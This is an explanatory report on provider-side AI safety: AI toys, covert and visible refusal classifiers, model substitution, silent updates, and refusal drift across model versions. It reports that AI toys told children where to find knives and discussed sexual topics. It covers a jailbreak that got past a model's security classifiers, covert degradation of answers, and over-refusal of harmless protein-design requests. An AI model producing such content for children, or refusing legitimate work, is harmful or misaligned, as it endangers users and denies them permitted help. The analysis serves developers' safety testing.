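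| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Adult subjects in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's model) | Refused most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags | Kept clear limits |
| Miko 3 | Refused most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation to develop |
| FoloToy's Kumma | Said where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexual subjects in detail |

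In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. When a researcher asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that an adult should help. Its safeguards got much worse in longer conversations. After a researcher mentioned a sexual term, Kumma explained it at length and then introduced explicit ideas the researcher had not raised.

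The researchers acknowledge that a young child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way, and they pressed the subject in the most explicit conversation. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the tests show what Kumma could do but not how often it did it. But the decline in longer conversations was foreseeable, because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

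GPT-4o's answers about sex, which included advice about consent, might have been acceptable for an adult who asked for them. Only the developer's instructions or the conversation can indicate to a model on an API that it is speaking through a teddy bear. Kumma had some safeguards for children, but the tests can't show whether the system prompt was too vague, the model stopped following it, or a filter failed.

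OpenAI's rules for young people did not replace the missing protection. It published principles for users under 18 in December 2025, after the tests, and *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes them as guidance for how ChatGPT should treat people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI told PIRG that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models, but it let toymakers build products on them under usage policies that require developers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG couldn't determine whether toymakers had to use them.

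OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November 2025 for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear and brought it back after about a week of review. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* lists the changes as stronger rules on age-appropriate content, tighter limits on topics, and safeguards on the company's servers that customers can't alter. When PIRG tested the bear again, it no longer gave lessons in lighting matches or explained sexual kinks, according to Harding's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025).

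It's unclear from the retest which change helped. Landymore found GPT-5.1 among the models customers could select, and inferred that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). But Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found that FoloToy's website still advertised GPT-4o. Testing the new safeguards with the old model would separate the two effects, but no one has published such a test.

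It is also unclear which provider's model FoloToy used after the suspension. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although the toymaker claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy also says its toys do not depend on any single provider by default, so a ban by one provider would not necessarily take a toy off the market.

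Safeguards may not work equally well with every model an application can switch to. Kumma's customers could choose the model, and when Murray and colleagues selected Mistral Large, the toy explained step by step how to light a match. It also warned that matches were for grown-ups, but that warning does little to protect a child who already has the instructions.

In December 2025, PIRG reported that another toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, had discussed kink, as Kumma had. Alilo makes products for children up to the age of six, and it advertised the toy as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. So a provider may be unable to tell from its own records which products use its models.

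Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's next round of tests, in November 2026. Two of the seven toys, the same Alilo bunny and GoLabs' AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safeguards again weakened as conversations went on. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys.

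For a young child's toy, a list of permitted topics is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a toymaker can't foresee every unsuitable word a child might pick up from an older sibling. Miko 3's poor memory made it a duller companion but also kept conversations from drifting, so a toymaker could limit how much of the conversation the model receives. The toymaker also has to test afternoon-long conversations, because a toy that answers twenty separate questions well may still fail after an hour.

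### When another model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice. The model still answered requests about developing advanced AI models, but Anthropic secretly made the answers worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety.

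Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or one request in about 3,300. That average could hide a large effect on a small group. If the affected developers accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, the share of their requests that received weakened answers would be

0.0003 / 0.001 = 0.30, or 30%.

The 0.1% is an assumption, but it shows why a low overall figure wouldn't reassure someone who builds AI systems for a living.

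Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase its power over the field by using its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

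Anthropic first defended the policy as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. Secrecy can have some value, since an attacker who sees that a request was blocked can rephrase it and try again. But it also misleads honest developers. A developer who gets a weak answer may spend days rewriting a prompt that wasn't the problem, or conclude from a test that the model is worse than it is. With an open refusal, the developer can at least switch to another model.

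Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The apology answered Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power, because the restriction itself remains. Anthropic now applies these rules to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Subject of the request | Current substitute | Charge for a refusal before any output |
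|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
| A narrow set of advanced AI-development tasks | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

Other recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5, now also have classifiers that can decline requests, so a developer can't avoid the issue just by choosing a model below Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out similar rules on switching and billing for the Opus models.

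When the pharmacy sets up a substitute, it can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three of its own from a permitted list. Letting Anthropic choose saves work, but Anthropic may change its recommendations and doesn't publish the full routing. With its own list, the pharmacy can make sure that only models it has tested answer its customers, but a customer still gets the refusal if the substitute is overloaded or has reached its usage limit.

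When an application displays an answer as the model writes it, a classifier can stop the model midway, and a substitute model then continues from the text so far. The API marks the point where the models change, but its opening message has already named the first model. If the pharmacy logs only that message, it will attribute the whole answer to the first model. If the application instead waits for the complete answer, the API discards the first model's text and the substitute writes the answer from the beginning.

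The marker is also missing from later requests that go straight to the substitute, because no model has declined them. To find out which model answered, as a pharmacist investigating a wrong dose would need to, the pharmacy has to check the response's model field and the record of attempts at the end.

For the pharmacy, a less capable model may still be good enough to find the maximum dose on a leaflet. But the earlier retrieval experiments showed that models differ greatly in how documents affect their refusals. The substitute needs the same safety tests as the main model, especially on overdose questions, which it is most likely to receive.

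### How much should a provider trust a developer?

Developers usually know more about their users than the provider does. A hospital can check who works in its toxicology department, and a toymaker knows that its customers are children. But a system prompt that begins "You are assisting hospital toxicologists" doesn't prove that the users are toxicologists, since anyone can write it. If a provider loosened its safeguards whenever it saw that sentence, attackers would copy it.

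A provider's failure can also affect all its customers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes how Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government banned its use by anyone without US citizenship. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other public models offered attackers as much help. Developers who had never asked about security lost access for nearly three weeks. The risk of such a suspension gives providers a strong reason to block too much rather than too little.

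Vetted access is a compromise in which the provider checks an organisation's identity and purpose, then gives it a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to the current version, Mythos 5.2. People who do defensive security work can also apply for fewer blocks on Opus models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

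This helps a hospital's research laboratory more than a small charity that advises drug users, because the charity may have neither the staff to apply nor a purpose that fits the programme. Vetting an organisation also doesn't vet everyone who uses its product. A security company can limit access to its employees, but anyone can use the pharmacy's website, so the pharmacy would be a poor candidate for a model without classifiers even if it passed every check.

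Providers have done much less to check developers whose products need stricter safeguards. For its March 2026 report, PIRG signed up for developer access with several providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as using leading models. At least five were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors.

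PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, spending less than 15 minutes on each. Anthropic's question about minors evidently didn't prevent this. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, argued that a provider should at least keep a list of the developers who say they are making products for children. The provider could then test those products itself or require a filter suited to the children's ages. It would still miss developers who lied or bought access through another company, but it would reach those who had assumed that the model was safe for children.

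## How can the model change while the application's code stays the same, and how often does it?

When FoloToy's bear came back on sale, outsiders couldn't tell whether new rules or a new model had made it safer. A developer can be just as unsure about its own application. The pharmacy's code names a model in every request, but the provider decides which model that name refers to and can replace it overnight.

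### What can change

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change in a served system's behaviour that the provider doesn't disclose with a named version and a date. An undisclosed change counts as silent regardless of its size, so even a small change to a filter can qualify. They divide changes into layers, which the last column of the table applies to the pharmacy.

| Layer | What the provider can change | What the pharmacy might notice |
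|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or the precision with which the computer stores them | The assistant refuses different questions |
| System | The provider's own system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools, routing, or the computing power allowed for each answer | A question about overdose that passed yesterday gets blocked |
| Surface | Which version the chatbot and the API each use, or a switch of model during a conversation | The manager's tests in the provider's app stop matching the website |

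A company can change the model layer by replacing the weights or by changing their precision, which is easier to miss. It can round the weights to save memory and produce answers faster. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this rounding, called quantization, can measurably affect accuracy on tasks near a decision boundary, even though the model keeps its name. A borderline question about paracetamol is near such a boundary, so rounding could plausibly switch a model from answering it to refusing.

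xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had three incidents in 2025 that required no new weights. Each time, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In May, for example, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The incidents concerned xAI's own product, so they don't show that developers on its API met the same prompts. But a provider that can insert instructions above a developer's can cause the same kind of change in an application.

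Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet went unnoticed for weeks.

A provider can also update its app and its API separately. On July 31, 2026, the Chinese provider DeepSeek retrained one of its API models but left its app and website unchanged, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). In November, DeepSeek gave developers access to the features of its app, including a safety check on inputs and outputs. Developers have to turn the check on themselves, and DeepSeek advises anyone who serves the public to do so.

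### Names that stay while models change

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Google says in its documentation that its automatically updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model. The name may not show whether it is a snapshot or an alias, since Anthropic's newer snapshots have no date. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

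DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat led to ten documented releases in nineteen months:

| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat | Main changes in DeepSeek's log |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Follows instructions better, including those in the system prompt |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with DeepSeek's coding model |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better maths, coding and writing |
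| December 26, 2024 | V3 | New model |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, Chinese writing and use of tools |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model with and without a thinking mode |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Details in a separate document |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | Details in a separate document |

A new version arrived every nine weeks on average, but the gaps ranged from one week to five months. In the first update, DeepSeek raised the model's score on a test of instruction-following from 63.9% to 77.6% and improved how it followed system prompts. Most developers would welcome that, but the model could also start following a careless old rule in a developer's wrapper that the previous version had mostly ignored. DeepSeek doesn't mention refusals in any of the ten log entries, so developers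 would have had to test whether those had changed.

In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to V4 Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. The newer names have version numbers, but they don't refer to fixed snapshots either. For example, deepseek-v4-flash pointed to a preview model in April, a retrained model in July and V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek says the July model has the same architecture and size as the preview and that it redid only the post-training. Post-training normally includes safety tuning, which matters most for refusals, so the July model may refuse different requests than the preview did.

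In September 2026, DeepSeek nearly replaced its flagship, V4 Pro, with the smallest model of its next generation. It first announced the change on September 9, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). The next day, DeepSeek (2026) confirmed in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that all requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash from September 14 until V4.1 Pro came out. It argued that the new model had done better on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties. On September 11, it dropped the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro available.

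Developers would have had four days' notice to test a different model, and higher benchmark scores couldn't have shown whether their own safety rules still worked. The reversal was also easy to miss. It is in the change log, but in November the original notice still announced the redirection.

A true snapshot protects a developer from this kind of replacement, but only until the provider retires it. Retirement dates depend on where the developer bought access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. Cohere stopped serving one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. After a model is retired, requests for it may fail, which the developer will notice. The host may instead send them to a newer model, and the developer may not notice the change. Groq, for example, automatically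 sends requests for some old Llama models to newer ones.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that even when a developer uses a dated snapshot, they can't verify that the weights, the provider's system prompt and the filters behind that name are still the ones the provider tested.

### The same model at different hosts

Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so two hosts may offer the same model under the same name but run it differently. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such differences in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. An endpoint is one model at one provider or host. Every few hours, their system sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and converts the answers into lists of numbers, as document search does. It then checks whether the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain.

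In November 2025, the system monitored Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no change, while nearly every round of measurements at the host DeepInfra set off an alert. Each host's answers were consistent enough for the researchers to identify the host from them. In December, the system flagged a change in the output of another host, Parasail, which hadn't changed the model but confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

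Hosts of the same model often differ in the precision they use. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 endpoints that serve OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Six of them, with labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", used lower precision and scored on average 5.5 points lower on a maths test than the other 13. The test did not directly measure refusals. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing language models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without labelling them. Of Abraham and Bucknall's seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision of each model.

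In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues studied hosts of open-weight models in late 2025. Hosts charged similar prices for the same model but differed more in speed, maximum input length, supported features and error messages. Some returned the wrong status code or an empty message when a request failed. If the pharmacy moved to such a host, its code might mistake a failure for an answer. A shorter input limit could leave too little room for the leaflets. Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusal rates across many hosts of one model.

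### A/B tests and staged rollouts

A provider can run more than one version of a model at the same time. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users or requests to different versions and compares the results. In a staged rollout, it sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The serving software can use a traffic-splitting rule to send part of the live traffic to another version without altering the model itself.

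A common way to assign users is to convert each user's identifier into a number from 0 to 99 and give the new version to everyone whose number is below 5. The same identifier always produces the same number, so a user doesn't bounce between versions. To widen the rollout, the provider raises the limit to 25, and later to 100. It can also assign each request separately, or whole developer accounts. The pharmacy would see a different pattern in each case:

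| The provider assigns | Effect on customers in a 5% test | What the pharmacy's own tests find |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | Anyone may get the new version now and then | A mixture, mostly the old version |
| Each customer | 5% of customers always get the new version | Only one version, if staff test under one identifier |
| Each developer account | All of the pharmacy's customers get it, or none do | The same version that customers get |

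Providers are known to run such tests on their chatbots. OpenAI described A/B tests with a small number of ChatGPT users in its May 2025 account of a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn. Much less is known about APIs. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists A/B tests and selective rollouts among the reasons one model name can lead to different systems, but doesn't measure how common they are. API responses don't show how providers assign requests, so outsiders don't know what share of API traffic is in live experiments, or whether providers exempt requests for a dated snapshot.

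Ristea and Mavroudis found that requests for the same snapshot aren't all handled by the same configuration. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled the request. From March to May 2026, the researchers collected the codes from 69,600 responses across six model names, always using the same prompt, settings and account. The GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024 returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any model name's responses.

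These codes probably reflect mostly hardware and serving software, and they don't prove that OpenAI changed any weights or ran any experiments. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what a code covers. It has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

### Why a small experiment is hard to see

Suppose the pharmacy's model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless questions, and the provider sends 5% of requests to a version that refuses 12%. The pharmacy's average refusal rate becomes

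0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.019 + 0.006 = 0.025.

The new version refuses six times as often as the old one, but the average rises only from 2% to 2.5%. To tell that rise from chance, the pharmacy can compare a period before the change with a period after it. The number of requests it needs in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) / 0.005² ≈ 13,800.

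Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the pharmacy an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. In 13,800 requests, refusals would rise from about 276 to about 345. A pharmacy that gets 2,000 questions a day would need a week of data from before the change and a week from after it, and the provider may have ended the experiment by then. If every request went to the new version, about 100 requests in each period would be enough.

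The formula assumes that customers ask similar questions in both periods and that one refusal doesn't make another more likely. Assigning versions by customer breaks the second assumption, because the same people keep getting refused. The pharmacy would then need even more data, and those customers might stop using the assistant. If each response included the model version, the pharmacy could compare the two versions directly and would need fewer than 2,000 requests in total.

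### A test that needs only one token

Refusals are an inefficient way to detect a change because each response shows only whether the model refused. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead used the probabilities from which a model picks its next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities. A change to the model's weights usually shifts these values at least slightly, even for an unrelated prompt.

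Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with its log-probabilities and those of the likeliest alternatives. The numbers vary a little from one request to the next, partly because the server processes each request together with other people's. The test therefore averages several responses from each of two periods and calculates

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appear, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the first and second period. Imagine that only two tokens appear. If one token's average moves from −0.4 to −1.0 and the other's from −1.8 to −1.4, then S = (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

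To check whether such a value could be noise, the researchers pool the responses from both periods and repeatedly split them at random into two new groups. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored each detection method on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The one-token test scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer answers. It could often detect the change after a single step of further training on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending the letter once an hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers.

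### What hourly monitoring found

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The table shows the total observation time for each company's endpoints, so two endpoints watched for six months each count as one year.

| Provider or host | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Years of observation |
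|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model, but most developers use it through a host, which can change the model's precision or the software or hardware it runs on. One of the changes on Azure was to GPT-4o, although the researchers detected none on OpenAI's own endpoints.

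The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a specific change, so some of the 37 could be false alarms.

The count probably also leaves out many small changes. Real endpoints are noisier than laboratory conditions, so the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and far above its usual level for that endpoint. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. These thresholds made the test much less sensitive in this survey than in the laboratory, where it could detect a single training step.

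The result for OpenAI offers some reassurance that its weights rarely change, but if a type of event doesn't occur in 6.9 years of observation, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. The test could also have missed changes to OpenAI's filters during those months. Its prompt, the letter "x", is harmless, so a stricter filter for questions about overdoses would let it through and leave the log-probabilities unchanged.

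The test also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. At Chutes, one suspected change altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a minor change in how the software converts tokens to text. A large S is a reason for the pharmacy to rerun its safety tests, and only those can show whether the assistant has become more dangerous.

Many developers can't use the method. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers and hosts, only 23% of working endpoints returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

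### Monitoring without log-probabilities

The method in the 2026 follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Normally, a model at its least random setting gives the same answer every time, but with such a prompt it switches between two answers. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives only one of them.

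To find these prompts, the researchers send many short inputs three times each and keep those that get different answers. They then record 50 answers to each prompt as a reference. For a later check, three new answers to each of five prompts are enough. They found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year at the average price of the endpoints they monitored.

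They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the 2025 survey, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different endpoints and different rules for what counts as a change, and 23 days is a short period. The 23-day study counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, so it could miss a change that the provider quickly reversed.

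One of the eight has a documented cause. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Together AI disclosed the switch in its public changelog, but applications that requested the old model by its full, versioned name got answers from the new one.

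## What do provider changes do to an application's safety?

When Together AI redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one, the applications kept the prompts, filter settings and code that their developers had written for the old model. Most developers work these out by trial and error. The pharmacy's staff, for example, try a question, dislike the answer, change a line in the system prompt and try again. After a few months, the wrapper contains dozens of corrections for one model's behavior, and probably nobody has written down what each one is for.

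### How a wrapper comes to fit one model

Suppose the pharmacy's first model ended every answer with a paragraph of general warnings, so the developer added "Do not add general warnings" to the system prompt. If the next model rarely warns anyone, the same instruction could make it leave out a warning that a customer needs.

How well a filter works also depends on the model it is used with. The pharmacy chose its output filter's threshold based on the old model's answers, and a new model may discuss overdose in words that the filter scores differently. In Karne's experiment, the number of harmful requests that got past the input filter and received an answer rose when the same filter was used with a different model.

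The code that reads the answers is probably the easiest part to break. The pharmacy's dose check might look for a number followed by "mg" and compare it with the leaflet. If a new model writes "half a gram", the check finds nothing to compare and lets the answer through. The code might also recognise refusals by the phrase "I can't help with that" and show the helpline in their place. A new model could correctly refuse a question but word the refusal differently, and the customer would not see the helpline.

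Even a length limit can stop working when a provider changes the model. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated March 25 to a version dated May 6. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a protest thread on Google's developer forum, one developer posted the record of a failed request. The prompt took 8,920 tokens and the whole exchange 17,112, so the new model had used all 8,192 tokens of its output limit. The developer thought the model's internal reasoning had used up the limit before it could finish an answer. Another developer reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

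### What a change in the refusal criterion would cost

Those failures are visible, but a change in how readily the model refuses can go unnoticed because nothing crashes. We can estimate the effects of such a change with the signal-detection formulas that separated the effects of system prompts. Suppose the pharmacy's model has a discriminability (d′) of 2.46, and the pharmacy has adjusted its prompt until the refusal criterion (c) is .30. An update then moves c up or down by .50, while d′ and the prompt stay the same. The table again assumes 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful.

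| | Before the update | Update makes the model readier to refuse | Update makes the model less ready to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal criterion (c) | .30 | −.20 | .80 |
| Harmful requests refused | 82% | 92% | 67% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.3% | 15% | 2.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, of 1,000 | 176 | 76 | 334 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 99,000 | about 6,200 | about 15,000 | about 2,100 |

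The model that refuses more readily prevents 100 more harmful answers, but it also turns away about 8,800 more customers with ordinary questions, and the pharmacy would soon get complaints. The model that refuses less readily answers nearly twice as many harmful requests, but complaints would probably fall because it refuses far fewer people with toothache, so a pharmacy that judged the update by complaints would conclude that the assistant had improved.

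Rewriting the prompt might not fully repair the damage. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, c differed by only about .25 between prompts that encouraged refusal and prompts that encouraged answers. If the new model responded to prompts the same way, the pharmacy could raise c from −.20 to about .05, which would still leave false refusals at 10%.

The half-point shift is an assumption, because Gupta and Tanwisuth compared different models, not successive versions of one model. Finding out whether real updates change refusals that much would require sending the same requests to each version.

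### What tests of successive versions have found

The best-known figure comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), which found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The test ran each answer exactly as the model returned it. Critics objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so correct code failed too. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the change would still have broken an application that ran the answers as they arrived.

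*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies of smaller failures. Ma, Yang and Kästner found that silent updates often made existing prompts work less well. Echterhoff and colleagues studied "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If an update fixes 60 of the pharmacy's 1,000 test questions and breaks 30 others, the overall score rises by three percentage points, but the paracetamol question may be among the 30.

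Chishti and colleagues also ran their own small test, giving 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and repeating each prompt three to five times. The models' database and login code remained fairly stable, but their structured output varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. When a prompt left out some of the data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested file anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty file because of security concerns. An application might treat the empty file as a valid result and fail to detect that the model had declined.

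This is weak evidence about the effects of updates. The researchers worked by hand in Anthropic's web interface, which adds its own wrapper, and several of their comparisons were between small and large models rather than old and new ones. They also report that Sonnet 4's code for one task passed every test one day and failed one the next day, and they suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. But throughout the experiment, some prompts passed in one run and failed in another. A model that passes 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time, so a failure the next day could be chance.

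Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, provide much better evidence on refusals. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three. The requests in each set described the same kind of task, but one used a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The team put each request to 19 models five times, always with the same two-sentence system prompt asking for a helpful and complete answer. The table shows how often three successive versions of Claude Opus refused.

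| Type of protein | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| From a dangerous pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or strictly controlled | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Moving from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have made almost no difference to a protein researcher. But Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about harmless proteins. No request went from refused to answered.

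Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter version wrongly refused more requests but was no better at detecting dangerous ones. The increase in false refusals is clear, but the test could not have shown better detection, because the older versions already refused every request in the riskiest group and all 15 in a separate set that asked openly for help with something harmful. A set of well-disguised dangerous requests might have shown a benefit.

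It is also unclear what Anthropic changed. Almost all the refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, which suggests a filter or a few standard replies more than case-by-case judgement by the model. The distinction matters to developers mainly because it affects what a prompt can do. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points. So a developer of a protein-design tool could hardly have undone the change in Opus 4.7 by rewriting the system prompt. Because Opus 4.7 had its own name, developers could at least test it before they switched.

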